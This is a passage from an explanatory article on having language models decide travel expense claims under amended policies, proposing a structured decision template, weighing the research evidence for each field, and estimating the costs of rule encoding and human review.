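However, Hany and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so a tie can mean that both answers were right or that both were wrong. The prompts for both methods included the instructions about amendments, so the experiment can't show whether those instructions helped. The researchers also acknowledge that their questions don't isolate the task of reconciling an agreement with its amendments, which the travel claim requires.

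A person could merge documents A and B into one current policy, so the model doesn't have to combine them. This takes time once per amendment instead of once per claim. Prior and colleagues' results suggest that leaving the merging to a model is riskier.

### A better template for the travel claim

The following invented version of the template asks for the facts and the competing provisions before the rule, and it drops the "confidence" field.

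| Field, in order | Entry for the travel claim |
|---|---|
| Facts from the claim | Overseas trip; booked 10 March; three nights at $190; filed on day 75 |
| Provisions that could apply | Deadline: 60 days (A) or 90 days for overseas trips (B). Limit: $200 (A) or $160 for bookings from 1 March (B) |
| Controlling document and its date | Deadline: B, because the trip is overseas. Limit: B, in force from 1 March, because the booking is later |
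| Exceptions checked | Conference list (C): **does not apply**, because the hotel is not on it |
| Calculation | 75 is less than 90, so the claim is in time; $160 is lower than $190; 3 × $160 = $480 |
| Decision | **Pay $480** |

The exceptions field accepts "applies", "does not apply" or "insufficient evidence". The decision field accepts a payment, a refusal or "refer to a person". If document C were missing, the model could enter "insufficient evidence" and refer the claim, noting in the calculation that the payment is either $480 or $570.

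This template is only an illustration, and the evidence for its separate features is uneven:

| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Decision last | Room for working often helps, but most of the tests compared it with no room rather than with a different order |
| Controlling document | Hany and colleagues gave this instruction in both conditions, so they can't isolate its effect |
| Date | Stating when old advice stopped applying helped in Ahmed and colleagues' tests, which used one document at a time |
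| Exceptions checked | A general warning about exceptions backfired for Opus 4.6; a field for each exception might work differently |
| Escape value | It stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing reactions to social media posts, but several other models rarely used it |

Asking for more steps can also lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues gave five models detailed instructions for translating a contract into logic but asked only for a verdict. All five did worse than with a simple prompt, by about 4 to 16 points. The new template does require the model to write the steps down, but its length may lower accuracy for other reasons. A developer should therefore compare it with the old template on claims with known payments.

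The new template's clearest advantage is that software can check more of it. A program can compare 75 with 90, confirm that 10 March is after 1 March, look up the hotel on the list, and redo the multiplication. If the model had entered A as the controlling document for the limit, a simple check of the booking date would have caught the error.

Li recommends this kind of check for restaurant orders, where a valid record should never trigger a transaction by itself. If the check fails on a safety matter, the system should ask the customer instead of guessing a correction. Li also advises storing the model's output with the checker's result, so developers can test later versions on the same failures.

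### Who pays, and when?

Encoding the rules moves much of the work from each case to the initial setup. In Nair and colleagues' airline test, average tokens per case fell from 11,684 to 1,175 because the model no longer had to read the policy, although its responses grew from 63 tokens to 280. On the short workplace policy, the method used almost twice as many tokens in total, 975 compared with 502.

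Expert time is harder to reduce. According to Han, Takashima and colleagues, the US government's Direct File system for tax returns cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. Language models can now write much of that kind of code, but Han and colleagues' repair method still depended on returns that people had already worked out line by line. A company without decided claims would have to prepare some, including claims for each exception.

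Referring doubtful cases to a person takes more staff time as the number of claims grows. If a company handles 11,000 claims a year, the system refers 10% of them, and each takes five minutes to review, the reviews take about 92 hours a year. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the referred claims the system would have got wrong. If it refers too many, reviewers may learn to approve them quickly.

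When the company next amends the written policy, someone also has to update the program that encodes it, check the exceptions again and rerun the old claims. Until then, the program will apply the outdated limit to every new claim.
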